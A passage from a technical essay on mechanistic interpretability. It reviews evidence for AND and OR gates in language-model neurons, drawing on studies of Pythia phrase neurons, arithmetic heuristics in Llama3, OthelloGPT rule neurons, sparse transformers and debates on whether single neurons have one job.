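| 0.1 | 7% | −0.03% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 99.995% |

Large weights push SiLU(g) close to zero when the switch is off, but they don't hold it at a fixed value when the switch is on, because SiLU keeps rising once g is positive. An error in c therefore still rescales v when the switch is on.

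The evidence that trained language models contain such gates varies a good deal in strength. The weakest comes from activations alone.

### Neurons for two-word phrases

In 2023, researchers searched the Pythia models for neurons that respond to a phrase such as "social security" but not to either word paired with a different word. These cases cover the important rows of the truth table. The researchers tried 21 phrases and found many neurons that separated the phrase from those other pairings almost perfectly.

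On a wider sample of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Such a neuron fails as a gate for one phrase because other inputs turn it on. Adding the activations of three neurons that all respond to "social security" but have little else in common almost completely separated that phrase from every other word combination, much as averaging three shared units reduced false readings in the eight-bit example.

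Neurons in the early layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as an AND of several inputs requires. This is only weak evidence of AND gates, because it is a statistic about whole layers and doesn't identify any particular gate.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also used interventions to study how four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete arithmetic prompts like "226 − 68 =". Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feedforward layers produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, a linear probe could read the answer at that position from layer 16 onwards.

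This required only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two operands and found simple patterns. One neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and others respond when an operand is even or lies in some range. The test for a result n between 150 and 180 can be written with step functions as [n ≥ 150] − [n ≥ 181].

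The model combines several rules to get the answer. Each rule raises the scores of the numbers that fit it, and the model outputs the number with the highest total. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 140 to 160. Only 158 gets all three increases. Adding the scores and taking the largest selects the number that fits all three rules, as an AND would, although no unit computes an AND.

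An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one kind of rule. The criterion was fairly loose, requiring an overlap of more than 0.6 between the prompts that most activated the neuron and the prompts covered by the rule. The rule therefore describes roughly what the neuron does and may have many exceptions.

The knockout tests are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points from a baseline of 95%, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that apply to a prompt lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer from the rules that apply brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

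Nikankin and colleagues report that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance, but that figure only shows which components matter and doesn't show what they compute. The rules don't predict the model's mistakes very well. Prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right. The neurons supported the correct answer only slightly more strongly on the prompts it got right.

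Anthropic found similar logic in 2025 when it analysed addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features from a second network trained to imitate the model's feedforward layers. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum while another computes the last digit. One feature on the second path acts as an AND of two conditions on digits. It activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Suppressing features changed the output largely as expected from their labels. Both activations and interventions therefore support this account, but the features belong to an imperfect copy of the model, and an AND feature in the copy need not correspond to one neuron in Claude.

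None of this work found a language model that splits an integer into binary digits. The closest example is a neuron that tests whether an operand is even, which is equivalent to negating its lowest bit. The model doesn't need greedy subtraction for this, because Llama3-8B receives each number up to 1,000 as a single token and could store whether it is even. Nikankin and colleagues cite binary arithmetic only in small models trained for it, and say it is unclear whether such findings apply to larger models. They also chose their types of rules by looking at activation patterns, so a neuron for the bit worth 16 could be among the unclassified 9%.

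### Board rules in a model of Othello

A model trained on a board game allows a firmer test, because the correct rules are known. In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters, trained only to predict the next move in sequences of random legal moves. Linear probes can read the state of the board from its middle layers with over 99% accuracy.

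By 2024, researchers had found neurons in the Othello model that follow rules with several conditions. One second-layer neuron responds when a disc has just been placed on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule can be wrong, because B4 or C4 may belong to the player, and later layers then have to correct the representation. The neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

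Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation, using up to four yes-or-no questions about the board per prediction. Every path to a high activation is an AND of the answers along it, and the neuron's rule is the OR of those paths. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

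These 913 neurons aren't necessarily logic gates. For example, the unit ReLU(x + y − 0.3) mostly counts its inputs. When all four input combinations are equally common, a decision tree fits its outputs of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.7 perfectly. To get a logical rule, the method then splits the outputs into "on" and "off" so that each group varies as little as possible. Only 1.7 ends up in the "on" group, so the extracted rule is "x and y". A rule extracted this way describes when a neuron is most active, but not whether its other outputs are near zero.

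Singh and colleagues partly avoided this problem by replacing the well-explained neurons with the trees' predictions, which keep the graded values. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. I would give this test more weight than any of the fit statistics, because it checks whether the model still works when the description replaces the neuron.

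They also tested single rules. For each square, they picked two patterns that make a move there legal, switched off the neurons whose rules matched the first pattern, and compared positions where only one of the two patterns was present. Outside the central 16 squares, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with the first pattern and 8% of positions with the second. The effect is specific to the first pattern, but the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the positions with that pattern, so something besides these neurons also supports the move.

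*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) gives evidence from a different test against the rules as an explanation of how the model works out which discs a move flips. Maar matched neurons to rules of the form "this many discs in this direction, ending at this square", then replaced all the non-matching neurons with their averages. If the matching neurons do the flipping, the model should still have updated its board. It did no better than with all the neurons averaged out, except in later layers, where many neurons were left unchanged.

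Maar calls this mild evidence against readable rules, and says the code may have a bug. The two results are compatible. Singh and colleagues got their clearest results in the layers that pick legal moves, while flipping is part of tracking the board, which happens earlier in the network and which they describe as more distributed. Keeping only a few neurons is also a harder test than removing them, because it fails if the list of rules is incomplete.

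### Models trained to have few connections

The clearest examples of logic in weights come from models trained to be easier to interpret. In 2025, OpenAI trained small transformers with nearly all their weights forced to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

The circuit that predicts the closing quotation mark uses two neurons in the first layer and a later attention head. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, single or double, which is an OR. The other distinguishes the two kinds. The attention head performs a conditional lookup: it uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

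Here the logic is readable in the weights, and interventions confirm it. The circuit still did the task after the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed the task after they cut the circuit's few connections. This is about as complete an account as exists of any language model behaviour, but the behaviour is very simple, and these models take far more compute to train than ordinary ones of the same ability. They show that a transformer can learn readable gates when trained to be sparse, but they don't show what ordinary training produces.

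### Whether a neuron has one job

For several years most researchers thought single neurons were the wrong unit to study. Anthropic (2023) wrote that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one image model. Shi and colleagues record that the usual explanation was superposition.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that this had been a misreading. A gated neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two signs as separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles were classified as having one main job, about 7% as having two related jobs, and 2–4% as not yet understood. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons that start with one idea and extend to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters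 "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Their example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

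That neuron is an OR gate. Its inputs share only the output they call for, so someone who sorts neurons by input will call it mixed, while someone who sorts by output will call it clean. These descriptions don't conflict, because they measure different things. The two findings also provide little evidence about truth tables. Detecting "do it yourself" may be one job, but it takes several words together, and a label doesn't show whether the neuron stays inactive when one of them is missing.

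In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that it adds a fixed pattern to the model's state, scaled by an amount that depends on the context. This is a useful way to look at gated units. Neurons picked by their inputs and outputs steered models about as well as trained methods, but they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

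Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects on theoretical grounds that features share directions in the residual stream, where many of them need storing, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that sharing in both places would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably isn't worthwhile. The phrase neurons in Pythia are the obvious counterexample, but they may be typical only of early layers, where the signs of sharing were strongest. No one seems to have repeated the three-neuron test on a recent model.

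### Weak activations

Most of these descriptions rest on strong activations, which are a small part of what a neuron does. For example, in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest responses of the Pythia neuron for "prime factors" were to German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 would have labelled it a detector of those words. Weak activations matter particularly for gates, because small outputs from gates that should be off can add up in a later layer.

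Cammarata answers that weaker activations are mostly responses to related things. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata also says that the 90% figure depends on how far down the activation range one counts.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small feedforward blocks (the experts) and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%. If leaks carried much of the computation, removing them all together should have done more harm. However, an average over ordinary text can still hide damage to a rare task that depends on exact values, such as long addition.

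Their descriptions of neurons also predict new activations. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text. This is an easy test for a gate, because random text seldom contains the inputs that distinguish AND from a copy of one input. For example, it seldom contains "social" without "security" or the reverse, so a description that mentioned only one of the words would score nearly as well as the right one.

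The amount that can be removed also depends on the model and on which neurons are counted. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Tigges and colleagues left the expert that processes every token untouched. When that expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the requirement to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The router acts as one more condition in the AND, because a neuron there can respond only if its expert has been chosen.

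inneratom-ai then measured 23 open models against the same 2.9% limit. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear label, writing out the rule behind a single predicted word would mean combining hundreds of thousands of them.
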